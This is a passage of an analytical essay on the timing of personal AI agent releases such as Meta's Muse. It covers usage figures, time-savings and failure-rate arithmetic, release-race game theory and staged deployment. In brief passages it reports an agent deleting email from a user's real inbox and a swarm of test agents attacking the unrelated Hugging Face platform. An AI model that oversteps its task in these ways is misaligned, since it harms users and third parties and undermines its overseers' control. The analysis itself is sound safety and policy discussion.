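Surveys can show what people want from an agent, but not whether they get it. Wheeler and colleagues presented 45 possible uses for an agent to 289 American adults who had used AI. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of physical or mental health, and often wanted to make the final decision themselves. If people don't delegate the tasks that matter most to them, a release will benefit them less than the agent's abilities suggest. Trust in the company matters too. Gadget Flow's *First impressions* cites an Oppenheimer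 survey in which 8% of Americans said they would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30% for Google.

Tan, who reviewed Muse, called it the most useful AI app he had ever used. According to his article, which Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, Muse went through hundreds of rows of his spending, found two duplicate subscriptions and cancelled them. It also got him a $44.99 refund for a newspaper subscription that had started after a free trial. To get this help, he had connected his bank accounts and email, which he doubted many people would be comfortable doing.

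Other reviewers had similar experiences. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, Muse drafted a reply to an unopened email from the power company. It found a forgotten dentist's bill for Mint's reviewer, but when she asked whether her gym rewarded members for referring friends, it gave her an offer from a different gym on another coast. These reports show that Muse can do useful work for some people, but not how often it does, because reviewers use a product for a week or two, pick the tasks themselves and are unusually good at noticing mistakes.

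### What the user counts show

A download shows that someone was interested enough to install a free app. They may have opened it once, failed to book a table and deleted it. Counts of daily and weekly users are better because they show that people came back, but a person can open an agent every day without saving any time.

The early figures for Muse also differ. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives about 250,000 daily users in mid-September 2026. Mint's *Meta Muse tops ChatGPT’s first 12-day mobile growth* reports Apptopia's estimate of 642,000 for roughly the same period, made without access to Meta's own data. Download counts appear in Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026) and The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users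 Since Launch* reports Meta's own figures from its 21 October call with investors.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | 250,000 | Daily users | Banyan Hill |
| First 12 days after 8 September | 642,000 | Daily users | Apptopia, in Mint |
| 1 October | 5 million | Downloads | Hutchinson |
| 1 October | 3 million | Weekly users | Hutchinson |
| Early October | 1.8 million | Daily users | Banyan Hill |
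| 21 October | 10.9 million | Downloads | Sensor Tower, in The Daily Upside |
| 21 October | More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had used Muse | Meta, in Asianet Newsable |
| 21 October | About 2.5 million | Daily users (a quarter of 10 million) | Meta, in Asianet Newsable |

By Meta's own figures, about three-quarters of people who had tried Muse did not use it on a typical day. This doesn't necessarily mean it failed them, since few people need help with a task like calling an insurer every day.

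Estimates of how many users stay also conflict. Sensor Tower found that 73% of users returned to Muse the day after installing it, almost twice ChatGPT's rate, but that ChatGPT was ahead from the eighth or ninth day, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie Prognose* (2026). Apptopia found that four-week retention was about five percentage points higher among people who installed Muse in September than among people who installed ChatGPT or Claude between January and September, according to HeadTopics' *Apptopiaデータ分析*. Muse seems to keep its users roughly as well as the leading chatbots do, which is good evidence that many of them find it worth having.

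Zuckerberg said people used Muse most often for shopping. In the *LifeVal* survey, consumer purchases accounted for less than 5% of total value. The early use of Muse therefore only weakly supports an argument based mainly on paperwork and care.

### How much time could be at stake?

Suppose that each of the 1.8 million daily users reported for early October saved 10 minutes a day. The 10 minutes is an assumption, though not an absurd one, because Muse had phoned Tan's insurer about ten minutes before it connected him. The total gain would be

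1,800,000 × 10 minutes = 18 million minutes, or 300,000 hours a day.

If we also assume that each user spends three minutes checking and repairing the agent's work, the saving falls to seven minutes each, or 210,000 hours a day. If some errands fail and save nothing, the average falls further. At Fo's completion rate of 71%, it is 0.71 × 10 − 3 = 4.1 minutes, or 123,000 hours a day. At OpenClaw's 42%, it is 1.2 minutes, or 36,000 hours a day.

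Rare but serious failures can change the result much more. The next table starts from 210,000 hours and assumes that each serious failure, such as a hijacked account, takes its victim 10 hours to sort out.

| Users who suffer a serious failure each day | Hours lost a day | Net gain in hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,800 | 208,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 192,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 36,000 | 174,000 |
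| 1 in 100 | 180,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 360,000 | −150,000 |

The gain disappears if about one user in 86 has such a failure each day, and a product that failed that often would be terrible. But some failures do far more harm than the loss of 10 hours. If an hour is worth $20, the seven minutes saved each day are worth $2.33, and a theft of $5,000 cancels the gains from about 2,140 days of use. To leave users better off, Muse would have to cause fewer than one such theft per daily user about every six years, and the incidents reported so far do not establish how often it causes them. The calculation also leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as the exposure of a medical history.

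The same figures can show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a month of extra testing would cut serious failures from 1 in 500 users a day to 1 in 1,000. Users would lose 174,000 hours a day for 30 days, or about 5.2 million hours, and then gain an extra 18,000 hours a day after the release. They would make up the lost time in about 290 days. If the company would have found and fixed the same faults within a few weeks of an earlier launch, they would never make it up.

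### When is a delayed benefit lost?

When a release is postponed, people still get the product later. Muse reached Britain in late November 2026, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026), eleven weeks after its American launch. At seven minutes a day, a British user lost about nine hours. From then on she could use Muse for as long as an American could, and she skipped its earliest and presumably worst version.

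Some benefits, however, are available only before a deadline. A family that misses the deadline for a grant or an insurance plan may get nothing for a year, and an assistant released a month later cannot change that. People lose the most from a delay when they need help with deadlines like these, and the least when they need help with errands such as ordering groceries, which they will still need next month.

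People may also lose less from a delay than it seems if the company could not have served everyone anyway. Zuckerberg said that a shortage of computing capacity was the biggest constraint on Muse's global release. If Meta's computers were already at full capacity, admitting British users in September would have slowed the service for Americans or left fewer places for them. A delay in one country would then mostly have changed who benefited first.

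Early users may also gain more than later ones. In November, 27% of American Claude users had used Muse in the previous 30 days, compared with 16% of ChatGPT users, according to HeadTopics. Many of Muse's first users were apparently already keen on AI. Incomplete data suggest that people who installed Muse in October were less likely to keep using it than those who installed it in September. If enthusiasts save 10 minutes a day and everyone else saves two, multiplying the enthusiasts' savings by a billion users would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

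The first users may not be the people whom a delay is said to hurt, either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites studies showing that people use chatbots and agents more in countries with higher incomes per person. People in knowledge-intensive occupations account for most use of one agent, Perplexity's Comet browser. Mike Moore of TechRadar complained that Muse's advertised tasks, such as monitoring a smart home, suited Silicon Valley workers better than most people. A free product should reach poorer users more easily than a $100 subscription, so this criticism is stronger against a paid agent marketed as helping everyone.

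The average also does not show how unevenly mistakes affect people. In the row of the table with a net gain of 192,000 hours, 999 people gain seven minutes each for every person who loses ten hours. A mistaken payment of $400 is a nuisance to someone with savings but could leave someone without them unable to pay rent. People who cannot afford an accountant may therefore gain the most from an agent that works and lose the most from one that does not. The calculation also leaves out time lost by non-users, such as restaurant staff who must deal with automated bookings.

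### Zuckerberg's case for "personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg offers a more ambitious reason for giving everyone an agent. In October 2025 he said Meta was building a leading laboratory to develop "personal superintelligence" for everyone, according to MGR Online's *ซักเคอร์เบิร์กเปิดวิสัยทัศน์ Meta สู่ยุคซูเปอร์อินเทลลิเจนซ์*. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Zuckerberg argues that AI will make people better able to do what they want in areas such as health, learning and careers. Radio Generation's *Meta reports 3.5 billion daily users as AI push gathers pace* quotes the prediction that people "will be more important in the future, not less". Meta's agents are supposed to learn a person's goals and work on them day and night.

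Zuckerberg's case also depends on many people using Muse. Meta plans enough computing capacity for more than a billion users within a few years. In Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, he says Meta does not charge everyone up front partly because he expects Muse to be more valuable to each person when many people and businesses use it. If a clinic and its patients all had agents, for instance, rearranging an appointment might take seconds. On this view, a slow release deprives people of the assistant and makes it less useful to those who have it.

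The main criticism is that Meta would control this personal assistant and profit from it. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Facebook and Instagram, which already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Reece Rogers of Wired, quoted in The Week, wondered whether Muse was more interested in collecting data about him than in helping. Meta answers that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems.

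Zuckerberg could be right despite his commercial motive. A free agent that earns fees from shops could be the only assistant a poor household ever has. But the motive is a reason to want independent evidence of the benefits, because Meta gains from a large network even if many members save little time. The promise of superintelligence adds little to the case for releasing the agents of 2026, which still make mistakes such as confusing one gym with another.

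Steve Dempsey, writing in the Irish news site The Journal, thinks Zuckerberg is betting that people can find AI useful in their own lives while believing it is dangerous for society. He compares this to people who complain about smartphones and social media but keep using them. If he is right, millions will adopt Muse whatever they tell pollsters. Their choice would be good evidence that it helps them but weak evidence that it benefits society, because they would mainly be weighing their own gains and risks.

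## Does holding back only leave the field to others?

Defenders of early release argue that a careful developer achieves nothing by waiting, because people who cannot get its agent will use a careless developer's instead. The argument combines three claims: somebody else will release an agent anyway, that agent will be worse, and whoever releases first will keep the users.

### What each claim needs

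To show that others would release anyway, a developer needs evidence that rivals have products nearly ready and would launch them even if it held back. A rival's launch a few weeks after the developer's own is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rival may have hurried in response.

The developer needs a comparison to show that the other agent would be worse, such as how often each product leaks data or pays the wrong person, because any developer can call its own agent the careful one. It also needs figures on how many people change agents, and what stops the rest, to show that early users stay. If switching is easy, a developer that waits can still win users later with a better product.

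Even if all three claims are true, waiting may still reduce harm. Suppose 10 million people would use a company's agent, and 10,000 of them (one in 1,000) would suffer serious harm within a year. If the company waits a year, 30% of them use a rival's agent that is twice as dangerous, and the rest use none. The rival's agent then harms 6,000 people, so waiting prevents 4,000 cases, though seven million people go without an agent's help. Waiting would increase the harm only if the rival's agent were more than 3.3 times as dangerous (1 ÷ 0.3). If 80% of people moved to the rival, the threshold would be 1.25 times.

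### A release game

Suppose two developers each have an agent that needs more testing. Each must choose whether to release now or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what the first developer gains from each combination of choices, and the second developer's position is the same.

| | The other waits | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Release | 4 | 1 |

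If the other developer waits, a developer gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the other releases, it gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as the same kind of game, then argues against that case. It cautions that the order of the payoffs matters and the specific numbers don't, which is also true here.

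Now suppose users punish an unsafe launch, so that releasing alone is worth only 2. A developer that expects the other to wait does better by waiting too, which is worth 3. One that expects the other to release should still release. There are now two stable outcomes, both waiting and both releasing, and which one occurs depends on whether the developers trust each other.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a rule for how much trust is necessary. If p is the probability that the other developer waits, waiting is better when

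p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the payoff when both wait, b is the payoff from waiting alone, c is the payoff from releasing alone, and d is the payoff when both release. In the first version of the game, the rule becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true. In the second, it becomes 3p > p + 1, so a developer should wait if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wait too.

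The next table applies the rule to other payoffs, keeping a at 3 and d at 1.

| Situation | Releasing alone pays | Waiting alone pays | Waiting is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment by users | 4 | 0 | Never better |
| Mild punishment | 3 | 0 | Never better |
| Stronger punishment | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Severe punishment | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Stronger punishment, and some users come back later | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

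A mild loss of customers is therefore not enough to make waiting worthwhile. The last row shows why it matters whether the developer that releases first keeps its users. If a developer that waits can win some of them back later, trusting its rival is less risky.

Real companies also face a similar choice again with every new feature and country. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, point out that this repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company can reward restraint and retaliate against a breach. But in practice, companies can cooperate to different degrees. If one company releases an agent that manages calendars but can't make payments, its rival may not know whether to treat this as restraint or as a launch.

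*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices; early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed. Participants in an experiment may not behave like company directors, but the result suggests that a developer's choices can depend on how it sees its rivals as well as on its own caution.

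### Does another careful developer help?

A developer that enters the market because it thinks it is more careful than the others also gives them another competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how extra competitors affect safety in a race to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

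A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, and s is 1 if the formula gives a higher number. With more teams, each one expects to win less often, so the danger of winning with an unsafe AI deters it less. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 1, alongside the risk from their formula for teams that know everyone's capability.

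| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Information increases the risk here because a leading team that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

These percentages do not apply to personal agents, because the model has a single winner and a single disaster, whereas several companies can share the market for agents and a faulty agent mostly harms people a few at a time. The effect of an extra competitor may still apply to agents. If a careful company's launch leads two others to cut their testing short, users as a whole could be worse off even though the careful company's own agent is safer. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

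### OpenClaw and the autumn launches

OpenClaw is the best evidence that someone will release a personal assistant even if others hold back. Peter Steinberger published it ten months before Meta released Muse, without needing any large company's approval. JawaPos' *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026) credits it with popularising consumer agents before Amazon and Nvidia launched theirs. If Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to wait, people could still have downloaded OpenClaw.

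But they would have had to install it themselves, and many people who have used Muse would not know how. OpenClaw therefore shows that large companies could not keep personal agents from the public altogether, but not that millions of people would have had one by October 2026 if those companies had waited.

OpenClaw is also some evidence that the alternative would be worse, since separate software could have enforced the instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost. However, nobody has compared the failure rates of OpenClaw and Muse on the same tasks, and a careful programmer who gives OpenClaw an empty test account may run less risk than a Muse user who connects her bank account.

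The launches by large companies are harder to interpret. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Muse, and Anthropic announced Duet about three weeks after that. OpenAI is very unlikely to have built dots in three weeks, so the product was almost certainly well advanced before Muse appeared. This supports the claim that others would have released anyway, but they may have done so sooner because of Muse, since a company with a nearly finished product can bring its launch forward. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, suggests that Anthropic's launch was partly defensive, since it gave Claude subscribers a way to hand over daily tasks without switching to a rival. If so, Muse's release hastened a launch that a defender might cite as inevitable.

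It is also unclear whether these rivals are worse. Duet has limits that its users cannot remove, such as the ban on trading securities, and Anthropic admits people from a waitlist. If Meta had held Muse back longer and some of its users had gone to Duet, those users might have been safer.

### Do early users stay?

Early users have a reason to stay with an agent that remembers them, because they would have to teach a new one their preferences, reconnect their accounts and decide which permissions to grant.

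Shao reports that Duet draws on the memories, skills and app connections that users have already set up in Claude. This helps Anthropic keep its existing customers, whether or not it launches an agent first. Duet came out six weeks after Muse, but could still have more information about a Claude subscriber than Muse did. Memory may therefore protect companies that already have a popular chatbot or mailbox more than those that launch an agent early.

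Direct evidence on switching between personal agents is scarce. The best clue is in HeadTopics' November figures, which show that 27% of American Claude users had recently used Muse. Many people were evidently willing to try a second company's AI, and some probably used both. But the figures date from only two months after Muse's launch, when few people had a long history with any agent, so they don't show how people would behave after three years with one.

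To test whether stored memories keep people from leaving an agent, researchers could give a random selection of users an easy way to export their memories and see whether more of them left. Simply comparing users who have many stored memories with users who have few would be misleading, because the people who like an agent most also use it most. If easy export did lead more people to leave, developers could reduce the pressure to launch early by letting everyone take their memories to a rival.

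Muse is evidence that launching first isn't a strong advantage. Zuckerberg said he had a good version a few months before the launch and held it back, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. OpenClaw and xAI's Grok Bot were both available before Muse, yet more than 10 million people set up a Muse agent in about six weeks. A small company might not recover from the same delay. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth said that a leading model is not enough to win without product, distribution and consumer experience. Meta can offer Muse inside WhatsApp, for example, while a startup has to persuade people to install a new app.

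Askell and colleagues think that the first company to develop a technology generally gains several advantages, but they acknowledge that this is not always true and that entering later can be better. Later companies can learn from the leader's research and from how customers and regulators respond. A company that launched after Muse, for example, could study Muse's published flaws.

### The argument about China

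Some people who favour speed worry more about Chinese rivals than American ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Donald Trump, for example, as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down but shares part of this concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

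The New Indian Express also describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. There are four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

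According to the article, this last outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips does not end it. In this model, statements like Trump's make agreement harder because they describe the winner's advantage as enormous. China has not welcomed Amodei's proposal either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes a Global Times article that calls the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

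This argument has little bearing on when to release a personal agent, whatever its merits for advanced research. Testing Muse for a few more months would not give a Chinese laboratory a better model. For the argument to apply, Americans or Europeans would have to adopt a Chinese agent during the delay and give it access to their email and bank accounts.

Releasing an agent early could even slow a company's research, because the computers that serve customers cannot train a new model at the same time. In a post on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg gave this as a reason to think Meta is safe. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his commitment to use most of Meta's computing power for products that serve people rather than for "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. But income from an agent could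 pay for more computers later, so an early release could either slow or speed up research in the long term.

### Market discipline or coordination?

Zuckerberg was replying to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Amodei (2026) had published three days earlier. Amodei argues that companies should improve the capabilities of AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform unrelated to their task. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

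Zuckerberg does not think the industry needs to coordinate. He argues that a company that neglects safety will fall behind, because people will not use agents that act against their wishes and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. His example was Meta's delay of Muse. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg and Amodei both support outside evaluators, so they disagree mainly about whether each company has enough reason to be careful when its rivals are not.

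They are also discussing different decisions. Amodei's essay is about developing frontier models, the most capable ones, whereas Muse's delay was about launching a product. A company can do one without the other. Elon Musk made this distinction when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's announcement of Duet less than six weeks after Amodei's essay did not contradict the essay, because an assistant can run on an existing model. The two decisions overlap when a company wants to build an assistant on its newest model.

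Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for assistants than for the frontier research that worries Amodei. Customers can punish a company for a bad assistant because they use it, but they can't easily do so for a dangerous training run they never see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a test and had no customers.

Market discipline is limited even for assistants. Askell and colleagues note that it works only if customers can tell how safe a product is, and few people can judge an agent's defences against prompt injection. Muse's downloads roughly doubled in the first three weeks of October, after researchers and journalists had reported several flaws. Users may still care about safety, since growth might otherwise have been faster and Meta had fixed some of the flaws quickly. But if the flaws drove away any customers, the loss was too small to be visible. In the release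 game, a penalty that small would not make waiting worthwhile.

Market discipline is even weaker for harm to non-users. Someone whose secrets pass through a friend's agent has no subscription to cancel. She might sue, but she would have to discover the leak and show who caused it. The company may also argue that the user gave permission, as Meta has done in several disputes. Askell and colleagues add that a company can pay only as much as it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough about very large losses.

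Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, despite its obvious interest in avoiding crashes, and people died as a result. One case does not show that competition usually has this effect, though. Askell and colleagues think established industries such as pharmaceuticals mostly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

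If most developers held back their personal agents and one did not, total harm could still fall, as it did in the example with 10 million users, because some people would use that developer's agent and others would go without. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that coordination is doomed if one party refuses to comply, and Zuckerberg has refused, but that claim is too strong for personal agents. However, the developers that waited would lose business and might not keep waiting for long.

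An agreement may also be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law might treat an agreement to slow development as a conspiracy among rivals to restrict output. A joint promise to delay assistants until a certain date would presumably face the same objection. Agreeing on a common safety test would look less like a cartel, because each company could launch as soon as it passed. OpenAI has said it does not need a legal exemption to work with rivals on safety.

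The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other large companies, because new ones could not afford to comply with the rules. The release game can hide this danger because it counts only the developers' payoffs. Both developers get 3 by waiting, but their users might be better off if the two competed, just as shoppers gain from a price war. A joint delay helps the public only if the agents need the extra work.

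An agreement about launches would at least be easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put an assistant in an app store. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Training is similarly hard to detect, because a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

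Amodei also hopes to influence other companies by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic leads, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi's main objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic encourages others to race to build more powerful AI by doing so itself, and that its safety practices are not good enough to make up for this.

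A company could try to lead by example on assistants without launching first. If Duet's limits drew cautious customers away from Muse, Meta would have a reason to copy those limits. Customers and agreements between large companies would have less influence over open-source agents, because a programmer who gives away code has no sales to lose and users can remove any limits built into it.

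## Does early release reveal faults that testing misses?

Iterative deployment means releasing a product early and improving it based on what the developer learns from real use. Its defenders agree with supporters of the Pandora's box argument that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if tests cannot reveal certain faults, more testing will not help, and the developer can find those faults only by letting people use the product.

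### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions in February. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest in November.

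*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI studied the risks between release stages. Four outside organisations examined questions such as how easily the model's text could mislead people, while OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no evidence that they were attempting it. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. They admit that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

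Each stage was also permanent, because anyone could download the published model. OpenAI did not fully control the timetable, since students at Brown University published their own similar model. Stability AI had even less control over the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It first offered the model on its own computers and planned to publish it later, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

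In 2019, OpenAI released in stages mainly to gain time for study, but by July 2025 it was giving a different reason, which was to learn from public use. It had just launched ChatGPT agent, which could operate a browser and act in a user's accounts. Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that attackers might trick the agent in ways OpenAI could not predict, and advised people to give it as little access as possible. He defended the launch by saying it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. He also said that society, the technology and the safeguards would all have to develop together.

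At least one earlier preview contributed to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes safeguards that expanded on those from the research preview of Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

### What real users bring

Tests cover only the situations that testers think of. They can check whether an agent moves a dental appointment, but may not think to try it when the user's flight is delayed and her phone is set to another time zone. Real accounts are also messier than test accounts. Summer Yue's agent worked well on a small test inbox, then started deleting email from her real one. Attackers may also be more persistent than testers, since a criminal hoping to steal money may spend weeks on an attack that a tester would abandon after an afternoon.

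Even perfectly realistic tests can miss faults if they include too few tasks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in public use handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing may therefore occur often after release.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent test tasks and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a result this clean is

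(1 − p)^10,000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. For any large number of clean tests, n, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Muse reportedly had 1.8 million daily users in early October. If we assume each gave it five tasks a day, that makes 9 million tasks, and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 2,700 serious failures every day. This is an upper limit. The true number could be as low as zero, and the developer cannot tell from 10,000 clean tests where in that range it falls.

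The developer would need to run 27 million tests without a failure to be equally confident that the product would fail no more than once a day on average. Users would complete that many tasks in three days. This is a strong statistical argument for learning from use, but a task counts as a test only if someone notices when it goes wrong. If users report one failure in 20, then 2,700 failures produce 135 reports, and the developer may think the product is much safer than it is.

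Developers can partly overcome the shortage of tests without releasing anything. Jones and colleagues put each query to a model many times to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They found that the highest probability rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extend the trend beyond their sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

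With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 2,700 failures could mean as few as 270 or as many as 27,000. The method also assumes that test queries resemble those of real users, so it helps with rare failures but not with those that testers never thought to look for.

### What a small release can find

A staged release finds common faults while few people are using the product. Suppose a preview has 1,000 users who each give the agent five tasks a day for 20 days, or 100,000 tasks in all. The table compares what they would experience over those 20 days with what users would experience in one day of the larger release.

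| True rate of the fault | Chance that it appears in the preview | Expected cases in the preview | Expected cases a day after wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 100 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 90 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The preview is very valuable for catching a fault that affects one task in 1,000, because 100 people have a bad experience instead of 9,000 a day. It would probably miss a fault that affects one task in a million. Such a fault may not matter if it makes the agent order the wrong cereal, but it would be a scandal if it emptied nine bank accounts a day.

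Adding users gradually limits the number of unexpected serious failures at each stage. If a stage of n tasks produces no serious failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many tasks should produce no more than about 30 failures (10n × 3/n). A developer that goes straight from 10,000 tests to 9 million tasks a day does not have this protection.

This calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that failures are accidents. Attackers violate both assumptions because they choose when to attack. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, works on one agent in 1,000 and brings in $50 from each victim. It would bring in only $250 from a preview with 5,000 users. It would become profitable above 400,000 users, and at 10 million it would bring in $500,000. A preview could therefore run for months without an attack even though the agent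 was vulnerable.

The history of GPT-2 loosely fits this pattern, since talk of misuse rose with publicity and then faded. Solaiman and colleagues thought an easy-to-use interface could later enable misuse by people without technical skills, but found it hard to predict when. So the lack of misuse in 2019 was weak evidence about what would happen once language models became more capable and more popular.

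### How learning from use changes the case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption, but Gans can reach a different answer because he assumes that people discover harms through use. In his model, a technology brings a benefit b per unit of adoption, but with probability μ it also causes damage d, which is greater than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals x, the share of possible users who have adopted it.

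A first period without bad news makes harm less likely. The revised probability is

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

If the probability μ starts at 40% and a tenth of people adopt the technology, a period without bad news lowers μ only to 37.5%. If nine-tenths adopt it, μ falls to about 6%.

If society can reverse adoption, letting everyone use the technology at once is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

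where δ is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the last is the benefit of carrying on if the technology proves harmless. Suppose that b is 100, d is 300 and δ is 0.9. With a 40% chance of harm, society expects to lose 20 in the first period (100 − 120) and gain 54 in the second, so the release is worthwhile overall. Without a chance to learn, it would not be. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error in the threshold it derives from this expression, but the expression itself is correct.)

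The next table shows the share of people who should adopt the technology in the first period, calculated from his equations with the same invented values.

| Chance that it is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
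| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

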